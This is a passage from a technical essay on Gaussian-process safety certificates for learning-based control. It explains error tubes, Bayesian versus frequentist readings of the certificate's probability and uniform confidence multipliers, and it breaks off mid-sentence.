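# What the probability in Gaussian-process safety certificates is a probability over

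## What a Gaussian-process safety certificate claims

A Gaussian-process safety certificate is a statement that a controlled system will stay inside a set of safe states with at least a stated probability, often 95 percent. The system may be a simulated pendulum, a robot arm or a car in its lane. Engineers derive the certificate from a model of the system, learned partly from measurements, and from assumptions about what the measurements don't determine. Physics usually supplies most of the equations of motion, and the measurements fill in the rest, such as friction or an error in the assumed mass.

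Gaussian-process regression suits this work because it returns a fitted curve and an estimate of the fit's uncertainty at every point. The error bounds that turn this estimate into a guarantee come from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gave an early and influential bound, and control engineers later adopted such bounds. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues used them in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) to build SafeMPC, a controller that plans a few steps ahead and always keeps a way back to a region where a simple backup controller is safe.

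### Regression with a Gaussian process

Let f be the unknown part of the dynamics, and suppose that an engineer has N measurements of it, y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where ε_i is the error in the i-th measurement. The regression starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives a number for the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

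which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and drops towards 0 once they lie a few length-scales ℓ apart. Other symmetric functions will do, so long as the matrix of their values at any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues.

A Gaussian process, in the definition that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give, is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel supplies the covariances. Similar inputs therefore have strongly correlated function values, and a measurement at one input carries information about its neighbours. The distribution before any data arrive is the prior. If the prior has mean zero and the measurement errors are independent and normal with variance λ, then the measurements and the value f(x) at a new input are jointly normal, and the textbook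 rule for conditioning one normal variable on others gives f(x) a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ_N(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_N²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_N(x).

Here y is the column of measurements, K the matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j), k_N(x) the column of similarities between x and the training inputs, and I the identity matrix. The function μ_N is the posterior mean and σ_N the posterior standard deviation.

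A single measurement y at an input x_1, with λ = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, illustrates the formulas. At x_1, the posterior mean is y/2, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the reading, and the variance is 1/2. At an input whose similarity to x_1 is 0.5, the mean is y/4 and the variance is 0.875. Far from x_1, the mean and variance stay at their prior values of 0 and 1. The posterior standard deviation depends on where the engineer measured, on k and on λ, but not on y, so a surprising reading does not widen it unless the engineer refits the kernel.

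### The norm and the information gain

The kernel also defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains every weighted sum of kernel bumps, g = Σ c_i k(·, x_i), together with the limits of such sums. Each function in it has a norm, which for a finite sum is

‖g‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).

A function has a large norm when it takes large values or changes quickly on the kernel's scale. For example, suppose a function goes from +1 at one input to −1 at another, and the two inputs have similarity ρ (again with k(x, x) = 1). The function's norm is then at least √(2/(1 − ρ)), which is about 1.4 for inputs far apart and 10 for inputs with similarity 0.98.

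Many certificates assume an upper limit B on the norm of the true f. If B = 2, f must stay between −2 and 2, and it can swing from +1 to −1 only between inputs whose similarity is 0.5 or less. For the squared-exponential kernel, such inputs are at least about 1.2 length-scales apart. B is therefore a substantive claim about the plant, and the engineer has to get it from a source other than the regression formulas.

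The RKHS gives μ_N and σ_N a second meaning. The posterior mean is also the function g that minimises

Σ (y_i − g(x_i))² + λ‖g‖²,

a calculation with no probability in it. When the measurements are free of error and λ = 0, σ_N(x) is the largest error that the fit can make at x for any function of norm 1. Kanagawa and colleagues collect many such equivalences. For someone judging a certificate the upshot is that the two formulas leave it open whether f is random: an engineer may compute μ_N and σ_N while holding that f is one fixed function.

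One more quantity comes from the same kernel matrix. The information gain is

γ = ½ log det(I + K/λ),

and it measures how much the data can teach about the function. Srinivas and colleagues introduce it as the mutual information between the function and the measurements, that is, the expected drop in uncertainty about f once the measurements are known. Repeated measurements in one place add little to it. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 1, fifty measurements at a single input give γ = 2.0, while fifty at inputs so far apart that their similarities vanish give 17.3. Every other arrangement of fifty inputs falls between the two. Srinivas and colleagues reserve the symbol γ for the largest gain that any choice of N inputs could produce; below it stands for the gain of the inputs actually measured.

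### Measurement noise and process noise

A certificate involves two kinds of noise. Measurement noise is the error ε_i in the training observations. Process noise is the random disturbance that acts on the system while it runs, such as a gust of wind or a bump in the road. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) writes the disturbance as w(t), which affects where the system goes next, and the observation error as v(t), which affects only the sensor reading. Goodall assumes that w(t) stays within known bounds, whatever its distribution, and that v(t) is normal with known variance.

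The same physical cause can be measurement noise in the training data and process noise at run time. An engineer who learns f from recorded transitions subtracts the known model's prediction from each observed next state and treats the remainder as a measurement of f. If a gust hit the plant during a recorded transition, its effect is in the remainder and counts as measurement noise, while a gust that hits at run time is process noise. Sensor error can also have an effect at run time if the controller has to act on the noisy reading, as it does in Goodall's set-up.

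Two constants describe the measurement noise. The engineer enters the nominal noise variance λ in the regression formulas. The noise constant R expresses an assumption that the real errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. In symbols, each error ε is R-sub-Gaussian, which means that the mean of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s. λ need not equal R². Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that their bounds hold for any admissible λ, and they leave open which value is best.

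### How engineers build the certificate

Write the plant as

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + f(x_t) + w_t,

where x_t is the state at step t, u_t the control input, h the known model, f the unknown part and w_t the process noise. The construction begins with the regression: the engineer collects the remainders, computes μ_N and σ_N, and so has a best guess for f with an uncertainty attached at every state.

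Next comes the error tube, the band μ_N(x) ± βσ_N(x) over all states x. The number β is the confidence multiplier. (Srinivas and colleagues write β for its square; here it is always the multiplier itself.) There are several ways to compute it, and they start from different assumptions. Whichever the engineer picks, the aim is a bound of the form

|f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ βσ_N(x) for all states x together, with probability at least 1 − δ.

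Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, call this kind of bound a probabilistic uniform error bound. A pointwise bound, which holds with the stated probability at each state separately, is weaker. It is not enough by itself because the states the system visits depend partly on the unknown f. The failure budget δ is the total probability of failure that the certificate allows.

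The engineer then looks for a controller that keeps the system safe for every function in the tube. Suppose that the state is a single number, that the safe set is the interval from −a to a, and that the process noise never exceeds w̄ in size. It is enough to find, for each safe x, an admissible input u with

|h(x, u) + μ_N(x)| + βσ_N(x) + w̄ ≤ a.

If the inequality holds everywhere in the interval, a system that starts inside the interval stays there for as long as the bounds on f and on the noise hold. Even an input that cancels h + μ_N exactly leaves βσ_N(x) + w̄ to fit within a, so no safe controller exists if a large multiplier β makes the tube too wide. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues want tubes as small as the required probability permits.

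Realistic controllers need a more elaborate version of the same step. Koller and colleagues predict a sequence of ellipsoids, each containing every state the system could reach from the one before. To get the next ellipsoid, they map the current one through a linearised h and enlarge the result to account for the width of the tube, the curvature of h, and how much the unknown part can vary across the ellipsoid. The planner accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region. In their driving example, the constraints are the highway lane and the physical limits of steering and acceleration, and the backup controller holds the car near the middle of the lane at low speed. If no new plan passes, the car keeps following the previous plan, which ends in the backup region.

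What remains is to pass the probability on. Whenever f lies inside the tube, the controller keeps the system safe, so safety is at least as probable as a tube that contains f:

P(the system stays safe) ≥ P(f lies in the tube) ≥ 1 − δ.

This form assumes that process noise is either absent or within known bounds. If the noise is unbounded, the allowed failure probability must also cover the chance of a large disturbance. The first inequality holds in only one direction because the system can remain safe even if the function leaves the tube, for example if it does so only slightly or at a state the system never visits.

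*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent certificate built this way. It keeps the SafeMPC planner but replaces the regression with an approximation that takes less computation, and adds the approximation's extra error to the tube. The test case is a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.150 kg, which the known model assumes to be 0.149 kg. In the safety proof, if the tubes contain the true model error, the planner's sets contain the true states, and safety then follows from the older SafeMPC argument. The pendulum's state has two components, each with its own tube, so the proof subtracts δ twice. The experiments use a confidence level of 1 − δ = 0.95, so if that level applies to each component, the guarantee for the whole pendulum is 90 percent.

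The same logic applies to a quite different control method in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The method computes the set of states from which safe operation is possible by solving a partial differential equation, using the worst velocity in the tube in place of the unknown true velocity. The paper first proves that if the true dynamics lie in the tube, the computed set lies inside the true safe set. Probability enters only after this lemma, with the choice of β.

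The control half of such a certificate is thus an ordinary if-then proof, and any mistake in it is one of engineering or algebra. The meaning of the 95 percent depends on the other half, specifically on what it means for the tube to contain f "with probability 1 − δ".

### The example used throughout

All the calculations below use the same plant, which obeys the equation above and has a single number as its state. The kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. Noise, function values and the norm are in units of the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

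| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | measurements from which the engineer learns f | 50 |
| T | steps for which the plant must stay safe | 100 |
| δ | failure budget | 0.05 |
| B | assumed upper limit on the norm of f | 2 |
| R | noise constant of the real measurement errors | 1 |
| λ | nominal noise variance in the regression | 1 |
| γ | information gain of the 50 measurements | 5 |
| β | confidence multiplier | still to choose |

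These are ordinary sizes for the field. Fiedler and colleagues tested their bounds on functions of one variable with 50 measurements each, and the function they plot has norm 2. A gain of 5 is well below the upper limit of 17.3, as expected when measurements cluster in a modest range of states and partly repeat one another. The process noise w_t has no specified distribution yet, because the calculation depends on whether the noise is bounded.

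### What could be random

A certificate for this plant would read, "the state stays in the safe set for 100 steps with probability at least 95 percent." That probability must be over something that could have turned out differently, and this example has several candidates.

- The unknown function f. Lederer and colleagues assume that f is itself a draw from the Gaussian process. So do Oh and colleagues, whose measurements contain no error at all, which leaves the function as the only thing in their problem for the data to be uncertain about.
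- The training inputs x_1, …, x_50. An engineer may place them on a grid or draw them at random, as Fiedler and colleagues do in their experiments. Inputs can also depend on earlier results: the exploring controller of Koller and colleagues seeks out states where σ_N is large.
- The measurement noise ε_1, …, ε_50. With the same plant and the same inputs, a second afternoon in the laboratory would produce other errors, another μ_N and another tube.
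- The process noise w_0, …, w_99, one disturbance for each step of the run.
- The calibration data, if the engineer sets β by checking the model against measurements held back from training. Oh and colleagues offer a variant in which simulated draws from the posterior take the place of held-out measurements, and there the computer's random draws join the list.

All of these except the process noise have taken their values by the time anyone switches the plant on.

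The wording of a certificate often leaves unclear which sources of randomness its probability covers. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), for instance, introduces the band μ ± βσ as containing the true function "with high probability 1 − δ", in a sentence that does not identify what is random. Goodall's definition of a safe policy is more explicit, because it puts the disturbances and the observation errors under the probability sign. But in the sentence before the definition, he gives the model's uncertainty about the dynamics as a third reason why safety is only probable, and the definition has no symbol for that uncertainty.

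For the plant in the example, 95 percent might be a share of the functions the prior allows, of the data sets the laboratory could have recorded, of the plant's possible future runs, or of some combination of these. These are different claims, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone which one the engineer meant.

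## What is random in the claim: the Bayesian and the frequentist reading

The tube μ_N ± βσ_N is the same whether the engineer treats f as random or fixed, but the probability that it contains f means something different in each case. A tube that contains f with 95 percent probability on one reading can have a much lower probability of containing it on the other.

### Two statements about one tube

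In the Bayesian statement, f is a draw from the Gaussian-process prior, the measurement errors are normal with variance λ, and the probability is conditional on the readings that the engineer holds:

P( |f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ βσ_N(x) for all x | y_1, …, y_N ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Given the measurements, μ_N and σ_N are known curves and only f is random. The probability on the left-hand side is the credible level of the tube.

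In the frequentist statement, f is a single unknown function. The bound has to hold whichever function it is, within a class that the engineer names in advance, usually the functions with norm at most B:

for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B,  P_f( |f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ βσ_N(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

P_f is the distribution of the measurements when f is the true function. Under P_f, μ_N varies with the measurement errors, and the probability is the coverage of the tube.

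For the example plant, the Bayesian statement is that, given these 50 readings, the posterior probability that f leaves the tube is at most 5 percent. The frequentist statement is that, for any fixed f with norm at most 2, the probability of recording data that produce a tube f leaves is at most 5 percent.

If we draw f from the prior and then draw a data set from f, the probability that the resulting tube contains f equals both the frequentist coverage averaged over the prior and the Bayesian credible level averaged over data sets. So if every tube has a credible level of exactly 95 percent, coverage averages 95 percent over the prior, although it can take any value for a particular f.

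### How to tell which statement a theorem makes

The assumption about f determines which reading applies, since both use the same regression formulas. Srinivas and colleagues analyse one algorithm, GP-UCB, under both readings. GP-UCB always tries next the input where the upper edge of the tube is highest. Their first two theorems assume that f is a sample from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that the noise is normal with known variance. In their third theorem, f is an arbitrary member of the RKHS with a bounded norm, the errors need only average zero given the past and stay within a known limit, and the guarantee holds with high probability "over the noise". In that theorem f does not come from the prior, but the algorithm still computes μ_N and σ_N as if it did.

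| What to look for | Bayesian reading | Frequentist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about f | "f is a sample from a GP" | "f has RKHS norm at most B" |
| Usual assumption about the noise | normal, variance λ | bounded, or R-sub-Gaussian |
| The probability is over | f, given the readings | the measurement errors |
| Examples | Srinivas and colleagues, first two theorems; Lederer and colleagues | Srinivas and colleagues, third theorem; Fiedler and colleagues |

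Lederer and colleagues state the Bayesian assumption, including normal errors, in a single numbered sentence. Fiedler and colleagues state the frequentist reading just as directly, stressing that their probability refers to the process that generates the noise and that the ground truth is "just some deterministic function".

Wang and Zhang's *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* introduces GP-UCB as a method that places a Gaussian-process prior on the unknown function f, but its analysis is entirely frequentist and treats f as a fixed function in the RKHS. Someone who read only the introduction would think the paper assumes f is drawn from that prior, when GP-UCB uses the prior only to construct the confidence band.

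The two readings also treat the choice of inputs differently. In their Bayesian proof, Srinivas and colleagues condition on the measurements so far, which makes the inputs known numbers, however the algorithm picked them from earlier measurements. A frequentist proof concerns data sets that the laboratory might have recorded, so it needs an assumption about what the inputs would have been in those data sets. Fiedler and colleagues therefore give one bound for inputs that may depend on earlier measurements and another for inputs that are independent of the noise. If the plant's inputs were chosen using earlier measurements, as when it explores while learning, an engineer can use only the first bound.

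A certificate can also combine different kinds of probability. The bound of Lederer and colleagues requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep f can be. If the constant isn't known from physics, they derive one from the prior that holds with probability 1 − δ_L, and add δ_L to the bound's failure probability. But δ_L is a probability over prior draws before any data arrive, while the rest of the bound is conditional on the data. The sum is still a valid failure probability for a function and a data set drawn together, but it no longer bounds the posterior probability of failure given the engineer's 50 readings, which might themselves suggest a steep function.

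### One unknown number

A case with a single number in place of the function shows how far credible level and coverage can differ. Let the unknown be θ, with prior N(0, 1), and let there be one measurement y = θ + ε, where ε is also N(0, 1). By the formulas of the previous section, the posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Its standard deviation is 0.707, and 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, so the 95 percent credible interval is

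y/2 ± 1.386.

Now hold θ fixed and let ε vary. The interval contains θ when |y/2 − θ| ≤ 1.386. Substituting y = θ + ε and doubling both sides turns this into |ε − θ| ≤ 2.772, which means that ε must lie between θ − 2.772 and θ + 2.772. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the coverage is

c(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772).

| True value θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
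| Coverage of the 95 percent credible interval | 99.4% | 96.2% | 78% | 41% | 11% |

This happens because the interval's centre is pulled towards the prior mean. When θ = 3, readings average 3 but the centre averages 1.5, and the interval contains the true value only if the error exceeds 0.228. When θ = 0, the pull is towards the true value, so the interval nearly always contains it.

Averaged over the prior, the coverage is exactly 95 percent, as the identity requires. If θ and ε are independent and standard normal, then ε − θ has variance 2 and lies within 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.772 of zero with probability 95 percent. But coverage varies with θ. It exceeds 95 percent when |θ| is below about 1.13, which holds for roughly three quarters of prior draws, and falls below 95 percent for the remaining quarter.

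The engineer can get a frequentist guarantee in two ways. The first is to use the interval y ± 1.96, which ignores the prior and covers every θ with probability 95 percent, but is 41 percent wider than the credible interval. The second is to keep the centre y/2 and assume a limit on θ. With one input and k(x, x) = 1, the RKHS norm of the "function" is |θ|, so B = 2 means |θ| ≤ 2. Coverage is then lowest at |θ| = 2, where raising it from 78 to 95 percent requires multiplying the posterior standard deviation by 2.58 instead of 1.96, which gives a 99 percent credible interval.

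### From one number to a function

For a function the pull towards the prior varies from input to input. Let w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k_N(x), so that the posterior mean at x is the weighted sum w(x)ᵀy, and let f_X be the column of true values at the training inputs. For a fixed f, the error μ_N(x) − f(x) has a systematic part, the bias w(x)ᵀf_X − f(x), and a noise part with variance λ‖w(x)‖² if the nominal noise variance is right. The posterior variance adds the noise part to the squared bias of an average prior draw:

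σ_N²(x) = λ‖w(x)‖² + average over the prior of (w(x)ᵀf_X − f(x))².

In the one-number case each term is 1/4. The width of the tube therefore allows for the bias of a typical draw at x, while the coverage depends on the bias of the actual f there. If f has norm at most B, that bias is at most Bσ_N(x), so a norm bound limits it.

Early research on the coverage of such bands was mostly discouraging. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, cite Wahba's 1983 simulations as the one exception. Wahba worked with smoothing splines, which are posterior means under a particular Gaussian prior, and judged the intervals by the share of data points at which they contained the true curve. By this measure, the intervals do well even for a fixed curve that doesn't resemble a prior draw. The posterior variance and the squared error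 are close when each is averaged over the data points, and for curves much smoother than the draws, squared bias is only a modest part of that error. The intervals are too narrow where the curve has a sharp peak, but they are wider than necessary elsewhere, which compensates in the average.

A safety certificate can't rely on that average. Suppose that in every data set a band contains the curve at 95 percent of inputs but misses a peak. Its average coverage is 95 percent, but its uniform coverage is zero. If the peak is where friction changes abruptly, the plant may well have to pass through that region.

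### Why more data do not settle it

With a single unknown number, the two readings agree more closely as measurements accumulate. After 100 measurements the coverage at θ = 3 is 94.1 percent, up from 41 percent, because the bias shrinks like 1/n while the interval's width shrinks only like 1/√n. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to any smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, where 95 percent credible sets cover the true value about 95 percent of the time in large samples.

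The theorem fails for functions. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied noisy observations of a smooth function under a Gaussian prior. Coverage of the credible regions tends to be larger than the nominal level. But for almost every function drawn from the prior, and for any positive number, however small, coverage falls below that number at infinitely many sample sizes.

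Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, reproduced this in a model simple enough to calculate by hand. The model represents a function as an infinite list of coefficients, as in a Fourier series. The statistician observes each coefficient with noise of variance 1/n, and in the leading case the prior variance of coefficient i is 1/i². The posterior mean then multiplies the i-th observation by n/(n + i²). With n = 10,000, the estimates of the first dozen coefficients come almost entirely from the data. Coefficient 100 has equal prior and noise variances, as in the one-number example but on a different scale, and the estimates of coefficients far beyond it come almost entirely from the prior. As n grows, the data dominate the estimates of more coefficients, but the prior still dominates infinitely many.

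Freedman then looked at the squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean. To a Bayesian, the spread of this distance comes entirely from uncertainty about the function. If the function is held fixed, part of that spread becomes bias, which is the same in every data set of the same size. As n grows, the bias term fluctuates, and for almost every function drawn from the prior it eventually reaches values any number of standard deviations above or below its mean.

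Under Freedman's formulas for his leading case, bias accounts for one eighth of the posterior variance of the squared distance and noise for seven eighths. The large-sample coverage of a 95 percent credible ball (all functions within a certain root-mean-square distance of the posterior mean) is then 96 percent when the bias term is at its mean, 92 percent when it is one standard deviation above, and 84 percent when it is two standard deviations above. Coverage drops below one half only when the bias term is more than about 4.7 standard deviations above its mean. The sample sizes at which coverage collapses therefore keep recurring, but they are extremely rare. For a function that really is a prior draw, the credible level of such a ball is a fair approximation to its coverage most of the time.

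### Truths that do not look like prior draws

Much larger failures occur when the truth is rougher than the prior. Szabó and colleagues summarise earlier work on priors of fixed smoothness, which found that credible sets typically cover well when the prior is rougher than the truth but can have zero coverage when it is smoother. A deliberately rough prior is therefore safe, but it gives a poorer fit, and the engineer would need to know how smooth f is to choose one that is rough enough.

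People usually estimate the smoothness from the same data, by picking the value that makes the readings most probable. This fails for functions that Szabó and colleagues constructed with long stretches of zero coefficients. At some sample sizes, the data resolve the coefficients only up to the end of such a stretch, so the function looks smoother than it is and the fitted prior is too smooth. The credible ball is then much smaller than the bias, whose size depends on the true roughness. A motor with smooth friction and a magnetic ripple too fine for the training data to resolve might be a physical example.

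Szabó and colleagues rule out such surprises by assuming a "polished tail" condition. It requires that beyond any point N in the list (apart from the first few), the sum of all remaining squared coefficients is at most a constant times the sum over the next block, from N to ρN, for some fixed ρ. The part of the function that can't yet be estimated from the data is then bounded by the part that more data would reveal next. Under this condition, a credible ball enlarged by a large enough constant factor covers the true function in large samples. The functions that violate the condition form a small set in a topological sense and are improbable under each of the priors.

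The coverage that result delivers is not exactly the nominal 95%, as Nickl (2015) points out in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, even for non-Bayesian methods. Szabó and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Low that, in general, no method can produce sets that cover reliably across a range of smoothness classes and are also as small as each class would permit.

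The squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice in control, performs worse. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors with squared exponential covariance kernel?*, analysed a close approximation to it, with the length-scale fitted to the data. Their theorem concerns self-similar functions, whose i-th squared coefficient falls off roughly as a power of i. For every such function, the coverage of the credible ball tends to zero as data accumulate, even if the statistician enlarges the ball by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n. Coverage fails because the balls shrink slightly faster than the best error that any estimator can guarantee for such functions.

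Enlarging the ball by a constant factor restores coverage for analytic functions, whose coefficients decay exponentially as the prior expects. For the much broader polished-tail class, Hadji and Szabó use a factor proportional to log n. Neither theorem gives the constant, so an engineer with 50 measurements can't get a correction from them. The theorems also concern balls in root-mean-square distance, under an idealised model with continuous observation, whereas a certificate needs a tube that contains the function at every state. Szabó and colleagues expect similar conclusions for sets of other shapes, and Hadji and Szabó found the same overconfidence in simulated regression and classification with small samples.

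### Why neither assumption contains the other

For the usual kernels, neither of the two assumptions about f is weaker than the other, because a draw from the prior has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one. An engineer who proves a guarantee under one assumption therefore can't conclude that it holds under the other.

Freedman's list of coefficients makes the reason visible. If coefficient f_i has prior variance τ_i², the RKHS norm of the prior's kernel is

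‖f‖² = Σ f_i² / τ_i².

A prior draw has f_i = τ_i z_i with independent standard normal z_i, so its squared norm is Σ z_i². Each term is 1 on average and there are infinitely many of them, so the sum diverges. The draw is still an ordinary function with modest values, but its high-index coefficients make it slightly too rough for the norm to be finite.

A kernel with only finitely many independent coefficients is an exception, since the sum then has finitely many terms. Even then, few prior draws have a norm within the running example's limit of B = 2. About 5 percent do with ten coefficients, and about one in 20,000 with twenty.

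The functions with finite norm thus have prior probability zero. A Bayesian theorem can hold for 95 percent of prior draws and fail for every function in the RKHS, while a frequentist theorem about functions with norm at most B excludes almost every prior draw. Srinivas and colleagues likewise conclude that neither of their own theorems encompasses the other. For most common kernels, functions in the RKHS can still come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region, including prior draws, but their norm grows as they approach a rough function. The frequentist assumption therefore rules out little until the engineer chooses a value for B.

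Functions with a bounded norm are smoother than prior draws, and the coverage results are favourable for such functions. In Freedman's leading case, a function of norm B has a total squared bias of at most B²/(4n). The noise contributes about 0.79/√n to the squared error, while the credible ball has a squared radius of about 1.57/√n. As n grows, the bias becomes negligible relative to the squared radius, and coverage tends to 100 percent. So if the kernel is right and f has a moderate norm, a 95 percent credible ball is larger than necessary once n is large enough. This suggests but does not prove that a uniform tube around a function learned from 50 points has adequate coverage.

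### Which reading safety needs

Lederer and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading is broader and more practical. The RKHS of a smooth kernel is small, and it shrinks as the kernel gets smoother. For the squared-exponential kernel it contains only analytic functions, whereas Lederer and colleagues equate the space of sample functions with the continuous functions. They also object that earlier frequentist bounds depend on constants that are very hard to calculate, so control engineers guess them. Their own bound needs the number of balls of a chosen radius required to cover the state space, which is easy to bound, and a Lipschitz constant, which can often be obtained from a simplified physical model. It also allows normal noise, which the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues excludes. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche,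 2021) repeats the first two objections.

The argument from scope is weaker than it looks. Draws from the squared-exponential prior are differentiable to any order with probability one, as Srinivas and colleagues note. Friction curves with a kink therefore have prior probability zero, and they are also absent from the RKHS. The draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but the 95 percent in a Bayesian certificate is an average over very smooth functions and doesn't extend to rougher functions nearby.

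Fiedler and colleagues have answered much of the complaint about the constants. Their multiplier uses the kernel matrix of the actual data instead of a theoretical upper bound on the information gain, and it allows any R-sub-Gaussian noise, including normal noise. The remaining problem is B, the bound on the norm. They concede that a value that is large enough but not too conservative can be difficult to find, and they leave a systematic method to future work.

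Fiedler and colleagues start from robust control, in which the controller has to work for every model in the tube. The true plant is one particular system, so the tube has to contain that system with high probability. They conclude that only a worst-case, frequentist bound fits this purpose, and therefore set aside the bound of Lederer and colleagues, in which the target is random.

The robust-control step is an if-then proof, so it works whether the probability that goes into it is over functions or over measurement errors. The choice between them depends on what the issuer of the certificate wants to promise, and in particular on whether the prior describes anything beyond the engineer's beliefs.

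Sometimes the prior describes a real population. A manufacturer who has measured the friction of several hundred actuators of one type can estimate a prior from them, and a draw from that prior then represents a unit off the production line. Srinivas and colleagues similarly computed a kernel for temperature sensors from the first two thirds of five days of readings and tested on functions from the remaining third. In such a case the Bayesian 95 percent is a real frequency across units, but unusual units account for a disproportionate share of the failures. If the actuators differed by a single number θ, as in the one-number example, those with |θ| above 2 would be under 5 percent of the production but would account for about a third of all the intervals that miss. The average therefore gives little assurance to a buyer who has reason to think a particular actuator is unusual.

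More often there is one plant and no population, and the engineer picked the kernel because it is standard. The Bayesian probability is then a degree of belief that someone else may not share. Freedman warns that even Bayesians should be cautious in such problems unless they find the fine details of the prior convincing. The frequentist probability doesn't require a belief about how plausible each f is, but it depends on B as heavily as the Bayesian one depends on the prior. It is also a rate over possible data sets, most of which nobody will ever record.

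The issuer can offer both readings, because one tube can support a Bayesian and a frequentist statement at different levels. In the one-number example, the multiplier 2.58 gives a credible level of 99 percent under the prior N(0, 1) and coverage of at least 95 percent for every θ between −2 and 2. If the certificate prints both figures next to their assumptions, a buyer with a population of plants and a buyer with a single plant can each see which figure applies to them.

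## Computing a multiplier that covers every state at once

On the Bayesian reading, the posterior at any one state is normal, so f(x) lies within 1.96σ_N(x) of μ_N(x) with 95 percent probability. A certificate needs a larger multiplier because its safety proof relies on the tube containing f at every state the plant might reach.

If an engineer checks the 1.96 tube at 1,000 states, a posterior draw of f lies outside it at 50 of them on average, because f has a 5 percent chance of lying outside at each state. The chance that the draw stays inside at every checked state depends on how the errors at different states are correlated. With only 100 states, that chance would be 95 percent if the errors were perfectly correlated and 0.6 percent if they were independent.

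A pointwise bound suffices at a state that the engineer picks from the data alone, and Srinivas and colleagues use this fact for the inputs that GP-UCB tries. In a running plant, the engineer can choose the initial state x_0, but the next state, x_1 = h(x_0, u_0) + f(x_0) + w_0, depends on f itself. For example, a motor with less friction than the model predicts will overshoot to higher speeds. Given that it reached those speeds, the probability that the tube contains f there need not be 95 percent.

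### Functions drawn from the prior

The simplest uniform bound starts from a finite grid of states and a limit on the tail of the normal distribution. For a standard normal variable r and any c > 0,

P(r > c) ≤ ½ exp(−c²/2).

To see this, write r² = c² + (r − c)² + 2c(r − c). Beyond c the last term is positive, so the normal density there is at most exp(−c²/2) times the density of a normal variable centred at c, and half of that variable's probability lies beyond c. Counting both tails, f leaves the tube at a given state with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The chance that it leaves at one or more of M grid points is at most the sum of the M separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Setting M exp(−β²/2) equal to δ gives

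β = √(2 ln(M/δ)).

With 1,000 grid points and δ = 0.05, the multiplier β is 4.45. Using the exact normal tail instead of the exponential bound would give 4.06. The union bound is loose because it counts every grid point's failure separately, although neighbouring points tend to fail together, but it holds for any correlations. A finer grid raises β only slightly because M is inside a logarithm, and a million points give 5.80.

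Srinivas and colleagues use this calculation in their first theorem, but they also divide δ among all the rounds of their algorithm. After 50 measurements, this raises the multiplier from 4.45 to about 6.0. A certificate that uses one fixed data set does not need to divide δ this way.

The plant can also be between grid points, and Lederer and colleagues close the gaps with Lipschitz constants. Let τ be a distance such that every state x has a grid point z within τ of it. Between x and z, f changes by at most L_f τ and μ_N by at most L_μ τ, where L_f and L_μ are their Lipschitz constants, and σ_N changes by at most some amount ω(τ). At z itself the grid bound applies. Adding the pieces gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

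|f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ βσ_N(x) + βω(τ) + (L_μ + L_f)τ for all x, where β = √(2 ln(M(τ)/δ)).

M(τ) is the smallest number of grid points needed to put every state within distance τ of a grid point. For a d-dimensional cube with edge length r, it is at most (1 + r/τ)^d.

The grid exists only in the proof, and nobody has to compute anything at its points, so the engineer can make it as fine as the extra terms require. Suppose that in the running example the kernel is squared-exponential and the safe interval is five length-scales long. Lederer and colleagues give a general limit on ω(τ) that depends only on the kernel and the training inputs. With 1,000 grid points, that limit allows βω(τ) to reach 1.75, which is more than the prior standard deviation of f, and bringing the term down to 0.07 takes about a million points. For this kernel, a sharper limit follows from the fact that the change in σ_N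 between two states is at most the RKHS norm of the difference between their kernel bumps, which over a distance τ is at most τ/ℓ. With this limit, 1,000 points reduce the term to 0.01.

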